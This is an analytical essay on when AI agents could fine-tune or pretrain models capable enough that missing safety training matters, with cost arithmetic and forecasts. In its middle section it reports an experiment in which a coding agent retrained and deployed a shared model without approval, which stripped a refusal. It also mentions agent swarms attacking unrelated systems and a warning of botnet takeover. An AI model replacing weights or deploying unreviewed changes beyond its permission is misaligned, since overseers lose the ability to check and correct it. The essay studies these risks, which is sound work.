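An agent can't repeat a model's pretraining from the published weights alone. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. For now, an agent can produce a model of this quality only by starting from someone else's checkpoint.

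An agent that starts from a base checkpoint also gives up what the developer's post-training added. The *Athanor* agents never produced a model that matched Alibaba's best release of that size, so an agent trying to score high has good reason to start from the post-trained model if it can.

So the most capable successors will probably start from models that have had some safety training, and it then matters how much of that training survives. In the work described earlier, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted through helpfulness training. That gives some reason for optimism, but the work studied only one kind of further training and one set of tests.

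### The hardware for a trillion parameters

Updating every weight of a model with a trillion parameters takes far more memory than storing it. The usual 16 bytes per parameter consist of

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy of the weight) + 8 (two running averages kept by the optimiser)

where the gradient is the calculated direction in which to change the weight. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each take 16 terabytes, or 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At the October rental price, those GPUs would cost about $700 an hour. A real job would need more of them, because the training text passing through the network takes up memory too.

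LoRA needs far less memory if the agent also compresses the frozen weights to four bits, or half a byte, each. The weights then take up half a terabyte, which fits in the 0.64 terabytes of memory on one server with eight of the same GPUs. The numbers needed to decompress the weights add around 30 gigabytes. If the added LoRA matrices have a billion parameters, they need another 16 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. That leaves roughly 90 gigabytes of working memory, which is tight but probably enough for short examples. The server costs about $28 an hour.

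Several real models are near this size or larger. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) describes Inkling, a Thinking Machines Lab model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active.

| Model | Parameters | Memory to update every weight | 80 GB GPUs | Memory for 4-bit weights | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 15.6 TB | 195 | 0.49 TB | 7 |
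| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 17.6 TB | 220 | 0.55 TB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB | 560 | 1.4 TB | 18 |

*These are minimums, without working memory.*

The arithmetic is cheap by comparison. Suppose an agent uses LoRA to fine-tune Inkling on 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each. By the 4ND rule, one pass takes

4 × 41 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or 2.3 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A model this large, compressed and split across eight GPUs, might run at a tenth of that efficiency, which would bring the total to 23 GPU-hours, or about three hours on the server. It would still cost only $80. Reinforcement learning would cost more, because the model would have to generate its own answers.

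Money is therefore a weak barrier to fine-tuning a model close to the frontier. The software is a bigger obstacle, since an agent has to split the model across GPUs and keep the job from running out of memory. Amazon's agents ran training jobs on a 550-billion-parameter model, but Shi and colleagues gave them human-checked training code to start from. Hosted fine-tuning services remove much of this difficulty for the models they support, because the service runs the GPUs.

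### What the agents' recipes reward

None of the three main projects gave its agents a safety objective, and none of their reported scores measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or accepts shutdown.

PostTrainBench scores seven skills. The one closest to safety is medical conversation, where a good answer may involve telling someone to get emergency care. A model could do that well and still help with a dangerous request. The benchmark also uses a judge to detect cheating, but it checks the agent's conduct during the run, not the behaviour of the trained model.

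In *Athanor*, Zhou and colleagues say that post-training shapes alignment as well as reasoning and coding, but alignment wasn't one of the six skills the agents had to improve. The hidden tests covered the same skills, so they couldn't have revealed a loss of safety behaviour.

Amazon's agents were judged by a contest leaderboard that measured only puzzle-solving, so a training recipe that helped the model solve one more puzzle would have counted as an improvement even if it ruined the model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

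This was a reasonable choice for the experiments. A four-billion-parameter model that solves logic puzzles can't do much harm, and refusing to shut down means little for a model that only answers questions. The missing safety scores also aren't evidence that the trained models were unsafe, since a model can learn to refuse some harmful requests from ordinary training text.

But it would have been easy to check, because running a refusal test on a four-billion-parameter model before and after training takes far less GPU time than a campaign of several thousand GPU-hours. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, sets out criteria for judging them that include whether a system keeps the capabilities it already had. Adding refusals to that check would be an obvious next step, especially when agents start from a finished model, which has some safety training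 to lose.

### An agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September by the AI security company Irregular, provides the clearest evidence that agents can damage safety training without meaning to. Irregular's researchers set up a system in which one copy of an open-weight model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint, so replacing it would change the application and all later versions of the agent.

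The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers invented. One request, for example, was to subtract 1.09 from a rating and save the result as a new column. The model had never seen kelp and got 0% of the held-out queries right.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It decided that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version with the new one.

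This happened only under some conditions. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. The model's ability also mattered. Capable models suggested fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process of training and replacement. Irregular's executive summary gives no percentages for these results. The experiments show that agents can do this under favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere.

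The setup also made retraining unusually attractive, because no model could have learned an invented language in advance and fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach one. Many real faults can be fixed more simply by changing the code or the instructions. The agent did nothing that looks like sabotage. An engineer with the same access might well have fine-tuned the model too, though most would have asked before replacing a model that other services used.

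Irregular also demonstrated side effects of retraining. In one demonstration, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. The second result concerns only one refusal, so it doesn't show that the model lost its safety training in general.

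It does show how safety training can be missing without anyone deciding to leave it out. The person who asked for the repair wanted correct queries, the agent delivered them, and a test of kelp queries would have shown only an improvement. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and evaluating and approving any new version before it is used. An agent with permission to train and deploy models shouldn't automatically be allowed to do both in one step.

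### Signs that missing safety training matters

A model without safety training can cause harm mainly by helping a person do something dangerous or by doing damage itself while working on a task. Outsiders could check four things that help show when either is a serious possibility.

How long can the model work without help? A reasonable bar is a task that would take a skilled person a full working day. Mozilla's September report put the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at about 12 hours, and calculated how far an open model would be behind from a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months:

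2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Dividing 12 hours by 1.74 gives about 7 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that report and is stronger than the models Mozilla compared, so a fine-tune of it would probably meet the bar, but the small models that agents have trained from scratch would not.

The next factor is access to tools and credentials. A model with passwords, a payment account or permission to change software can cause damage directly, while one that can only answer questions depends on a person to act. Access depends mostly on where people use the model, so it can change overnight without further training.

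The third thing to check is whether the model is deployed without review. Most published experiments end with a saved checkpoint that isn't deployed, so it harms nobody. Irregular's agent both trained the new model and deployed it, which removed the step where a person would normally test it.

A model with dangerous knowledge can cause harm without using tools or carrying out long tasks. The relevant test is whether its answers would give someone planning a serious attack substantially more help than they could already find elsewhere. A fine-tune of a large open-weight model keeps most of that model's knowledge, while a model that agents trained on code or mathematics for a day has little dangerous knowledge.

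Missing safety training matters for misuse if the model has dangerous knowledge and people can use it. It matters for accidents if the model can work for a long time, has access to real systems and has not been properly reviewed. The *Athanor* model meets neither set of conditions. A lightly fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro is plausibly capable enough to meet both, so whether it does depends on who can use it and what they connect it to.

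### Has the bar already been met?

One side argues that once strong open-weight models became available, agents could produce models capable enough for missing safety training to matter. The best such model is about three months behind the public frontier, a server costing $28 an hour can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model, and agents already know how to run such jobs. Because the checkpoint is already capable, an agent doesn't need to be good at research. It only has to train the model on something useful and damage its safety behaviour in the process, as happened to one refusal in Irregular's experiments. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a related problem, in which agents that keep modifying themselves drift into unsafe behaviour even though nobody is attacking them.

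The other side replies that this risk comes from open-weight models and has little to do with agents. Anyone who wants Kimi K3.1 Pro without its refusals can download it and fine-tune it. As long as agents' models are no better than the checkpoints they started from, a criminal or a careless company gains almost nothing by having an agent do the training. The large jobs so far support this view. Amazon's 550-billion-parameter run was reported without any evidence of the model's quality, and the best measured 30-billion-parameter model performed worse than Nvidia's own release. Wen's survey also found that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement", so there is little sign that agents' models will soon surpass the ones people build.

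That reply is convincing for misuse. Someone seeking dangerous help will choose the most capable model available, which for now is a developer's original release or a version from which people have removed the refusals. Agents make removing refusals slightly easier, but the decision to publish the weights matters more.

This argument works much less well for accidents. A company whose agent has replaced its model expects the behaviour of the model it chose and tested, but the new one may behave differently, with access to the same passwords and customers. The existence of an equally unsafe model elsewhere doesn't reduce that risk. A person who removes a model's refusals also knows what they have done, whereas the company may not find out until something goes wrong.

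The sceptics' best answer is that these accidents require a company to host its own model, give a coding agent access to the weights and training tools, and let it deploy the result without approval. Probably few companies do all of this today, and those that do could fix the problem by requiring approval. The first side can reply that companies tend to remove approval steps after an agent has worked well for a few months, and that a maintenance agent with broad permissions is convenient. There is no good data on how common such setups are, and a survey of companies that host open-weight models would do more to settle this than another training benchmark.

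The comparison with downloadable models also fails inside the leading AI companies, because their agents can start from private checkpoints that may be better than anything the public can download. Anthropic's agents post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 with the goal of making it safer, but an agent with the same access and a different goal could produce a highly capable model with less safety training than the one Anthropic released. Outsiders couldn't download that model, so the main protection would be the company's own rules about what agents may train and who must check a model before anyone uses it.

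## When could agents train models capable enough for missing safety training to matter?

Agents can probably already produce models capable enough for missing safety training to matter by post-training existing ones. An agent that starts from a strong open-weight model ends up with a capable one almost regardless of its own skill, so when this happens depends on when companies let agents train and deploy models unchecked. Agents will be able to train comparably capable models from scratch later, between 2028 and 2030 if we extrapolate from current budgets, but a company could bring that forward by giving one agent many more chips.

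### What the post-training route still lacks

Amazon's agents have already run the whole loop at 550 billion parameters, and lightly fine-tuning a model with nearly a trillion parameters might cost about $80. Reliability is still a problem because an agent must fetch the weights, split the model across GPUs, train it, test it and deploy it without failing at any step. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole job 59% of the time. Raising the success rate to 98% per step raises the completion rate to 90%.

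People have also helped in the longest projects, by checking the code in advance or replacing lost machines. Agents may soon be able to provide this help instead. Zhou and colleagues define the operator of an *Athanor* campaign as either a person or an agent acting on a person's behalf.

Agents' unreliability offers less protection than it might seem. A job that crashes usually leaves the old model in place, and the agent can try again. A job is dangerous when it finishes, passes the visible test and removes some safety behaviour that nobody tested.

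Budget matters more when the agent has to improve the model a lot. The *Athanor* agents needed about $11,800 to bring a four-billion-parameter model level with Alibaba's release. Alibaba had the advantage of training its version on the output of its own larger models. Nobody can calculate what the same effort would achieve at 100 times the size because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, no stable law relates post-training compute to performance when the recipe keeps changing. A scored result above 100 billion parameters seems likely in 2027, since OpenRSI has already designed a task at that scale, but missing safety training can matter without such a result.

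That leaves access, meaning permission to change the weights and put the result into use. No technical trend shows when agents will get it, but companies will probably give them more permissions as they make fewer obvious mistakes. Accidents of the kind Irregular demonstrated could therefore become more likely as agents get better.

### Extrapolating to a capable model from scratch

PreTrainBench gives an agent about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, which is 36,000 times as much. Two things can close that gap. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and sponsors can give agents more compute. If the first improves by a factor of g each year and the second by a factor of b, the time needed is

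years = ln(gap) / ln(g × b)

A common estimate, from before AI was doing much of the research, is that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the 36,000-fold gap closes in ln(36,000) / ln(30) ≈ 3.1 years if budgets grow tenfold a year, or 4.8 years if they grow threefold.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts efficiency gains only from today. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If efficiency has improved threefold a year in the four years since, matching GPT-4 should now take about 3⁴ = 81 times less compute, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 provides some support for this. By the end of 2024, it came close to GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4, with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

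Efficiency gains may also have sped up. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would become about eightfold (3^1.9 ≈ 8). This assumption is generous because the score also reflects growing training compute and because agents elsewhere can't use Anthropic's private methods.

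The calculation is too optimistic in another respect. GPT-4 could complete only software tasks that take people a few minutes, but accidents would become a serious concern at tasks that take a full working day. Magic's largest pretraining run is a more useful target. It produced a model that beat the open-weight base models the company tested, and it cost around $4 million, which would buy about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the October price for H100s.

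| Model to match | FLOP needed now | Times PreTrainBench's budget | Years if g = 3, b = 3 | Years if g = 3, b = 10 | Years if g = 8, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, repeating the original run | 2 × 10²⁵ | 36,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4, with today's methods | 2.5 × 10²³ | 450 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Magic's largest run | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

If we count from December 2026, the dates in the last row fall between late 2028 and mid-2030. The agent would then need more compute to post-train the model. That model would have no safety post-training to preserve, unlike a finished model that an agent fine-tunes.

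### Budgets measure what sponsors spend

The growth rate for budgets is the least reliable number in the calculation. PostTrainBench allowed 10 GPU-hours in March 2026 and PreTrainBench allowed 384 in December, which is equivalent to 130-fold growth a year. But the smallest tasks in Mini-Frontier-Lab, another December benchmark, allow only 24 GPU-hours, which would make the growth about threefold a year.

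PreTrainBench tests pretraining, which needs more compute than fine-tuning a small model, and its designers had the GPUs to run it. The 38-fold increase between March and December therefore doesn't mean that agents became 38 times better at training. A sponsor with more money could quickly put agents several years ahead of the trend. Repeating GPT-4's training run would take about 14 million H100-hours, or $48 million at the October price, and any leading AI company could give an agent that much compute now.

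The extrapolation therefore estimates when an agent will be given enough compute, if sponsors keep increasing budgets steadily. It provides little evidence of whether the agent could use that compute well. In RSI Arena, agents left almost a third of a much smaller budget unused.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are a better guide to ability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

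Pretraining a capable model would take one person about 500 working hours, based on the three months that the 801 team's main run took. Getting from 27 hours to 500 takes log₂(500/27) ≈ 4.2 doublings, which at the current rate would take 15 months, until early 2028.

But a 50% chance of success is low for a job that costs millions of dollars. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, expected models to complete tasks of about six hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and thought in October that this was on track. Reaching 500 hours from there would take 6.4 doublings, or 23 months, which moves the date to late 2028.

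The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the dates above by about four months either way. The trend could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert.

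A constant doubling time also doesn't mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular for longer tasks, but there are few tasks of hundreds of hours to test whether that continues.

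### Work that is hard to score

The largest doubt is whether this applies to the decisions that matter in a big training run. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

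Deciding whether a pretraining run is going wrong, and whether to spend another million dollars on it, looks more like the judgement tasks. An agent could be excellent at every coding task in METR's collection and still be bad at these decisions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference using AI companies' internal figures. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data on research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If an agent's practical horizon is 33 times shorter, it is log₂(33) ≈ 5 doublings behind, which would add about 18 months to the dates above. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, which would make the delay longer.

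That comparison is a useful correction, but it probably understates what agents can do. Tasks at a company come with missing context, unclear instructions and half-finished code, and people can choose which tasks to give an agent. Benchmarks remove most of these difficulties. Pretraining from scratch falls in between, because the goal is clear but many of the problems that come up are not.

### Published dates for automated research

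In October 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It arguably met the first target in a weak sense. Two months after the deadline, OpenAI reported that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and a human intern with that record would be useful under supervision. The 2028 target is much more relevant here because a real automated researcher should be able to direct a training run.

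The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this sooner. It became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use milestones defined by what a company would prefer to give up:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

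These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 10, everyone in the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

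The group's model estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs. These estimates were first based on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They came to prefer basing them on how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how quickly that gain doubles and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

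METR's report on Anthropic then implied faster progress than the model had predicted. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

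The February date deserves less weight than the others, although it is reasonable to update on surprising evidence. That date comes from the few simulated futures in which an already mistaken model happened to match one number. The number is also uncertain, because the 80% is METR's guess and METR's estimates of the overall speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9. The predicted dates moved later when the forecasters also required the simulated futures to match a smaller speed-up in May.

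Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about a similar period. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The warning followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His forecast applies to misaligned agents regardless of who trained them. If he is right, a near-frontier successor model with missing safety training could do very serious damage by September 2027.

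Deliberate delays could push all of these dates back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has started by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

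Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would not delay an agent outside Anthropic that fine-tunes an open-weight model.

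### How far to trust the forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI ability have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. In a 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

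Company leaders erred slightly in the opposite direction. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same correction applies to Amodei's warning, his 6 to 12 months would become 6 months to 3 years, or March 2027 to September 2029.

*AI 2027*'s predictions have held up well for such a bold scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. Todd cites a newer figure of 70–90%. These grades come from the group that wrote the scenario, so they call for some caution. At 70–90% of the expected pace, something the group now expects in 12 months would take 13 to 17, so a Superhuman AI Researcher forecast for late 2027 would arrive around early 2028.

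Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most other benchmarks, but was off by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of up to 27 hours is only a little above the January forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

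All these scores come from a short period of accelerating progress, so they don't show how well anyone would predict a slowdown. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Growth hadn't slowed by November, but it still could in 2027.

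The record is also better evidence about what AI can do than about how much people use it. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. Similarly, companies may not let agents run large training jobs as soon as the agents are able to.

### Will scarce compute hold agents back?

Some people expect a shortage of compute to slow all of this down, even if agents become excellent researchers. AI research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and an agent that thinks faster doesn't get more chips. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share w of a research project, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

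1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

which can never exceed 1/w. The agents in the *Athanor* campaign were idle for 87% of their session time, so infinitely fast thinking would have made them only 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15 times as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute to grow more slowly in the coming years, and an agent-run project would have to compete for chips with paying customers and the company's own researchers.

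Better research can replace some of the compute. The formula assumes a fixed set of experiments, but a good researcher chooses more informative ones and needs fewer. In *TasteVal*, the best model needed less than half as much compute as the experts. Better training methods can save far more compute. Magic's 50-fold saving, if agents could use it, would equal about 1.7 years of budget growth at tenfold per year.

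METR's work at Anthropic partly supports this reply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour, not limited by compute, rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. Some methods may also work only at large scale, so researchers would need bigger training runs to discover or use them. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

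Both sides could be right, because they are mostly arguing about whether AI research will keep accelerating. A chip shortage could easily keep billion-dollar frontier training runs out of agents' reach for years. But a model capable enough for missing safety training to matter needs much less compute, and better methods will reduce that amount every year. Scarce compute is therefore a weak reason to expect a long delay before agents can train such a model from scratch, and it hardly affects fine-tuning.

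### What would move the dates

The most informative test would be to have an agent run a single pretraining job of 10,000 GPU-hours or more, then compare the finished model with one that people trained on the same budget. If the agent's model were about as good, the from-scratch dates should move towards 2028 or earlier, since money would be the main remaining constraint. A much worse model would suggest that the extrapolation is too optimistic, however fast budgets grow.

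METR's evaluation-design task is a good early indicator of agents' judgement because the current score is so low. If METR's staff wanted to use even a few AI-designed evaluations, that would be stronger evidence than another doubling of time horizons on coding tasks. Internal data from OpenAI and Google would also help. Naam's 18-month correction would shrink if their agents' horizons on real work started to catch up with their horizons on benchmarks.

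A doubling time of six months or longer through 2027 would move the projected date for 500-hour tasks at 80% reliability from late 2028 to early 2030.

For the post-training route, most of the signs to look for are in how companies use agents. A fine-tuning service that lets an agent train and deploy a model with the same credentials would bring the risk closer, even if no model improved. The first confirmed case of an agent replacing a company's model without approval, outside an experiment, would also bring it closer. Requiring approval for changes to model weights would delay the risk, and companies could start doing this immediately.
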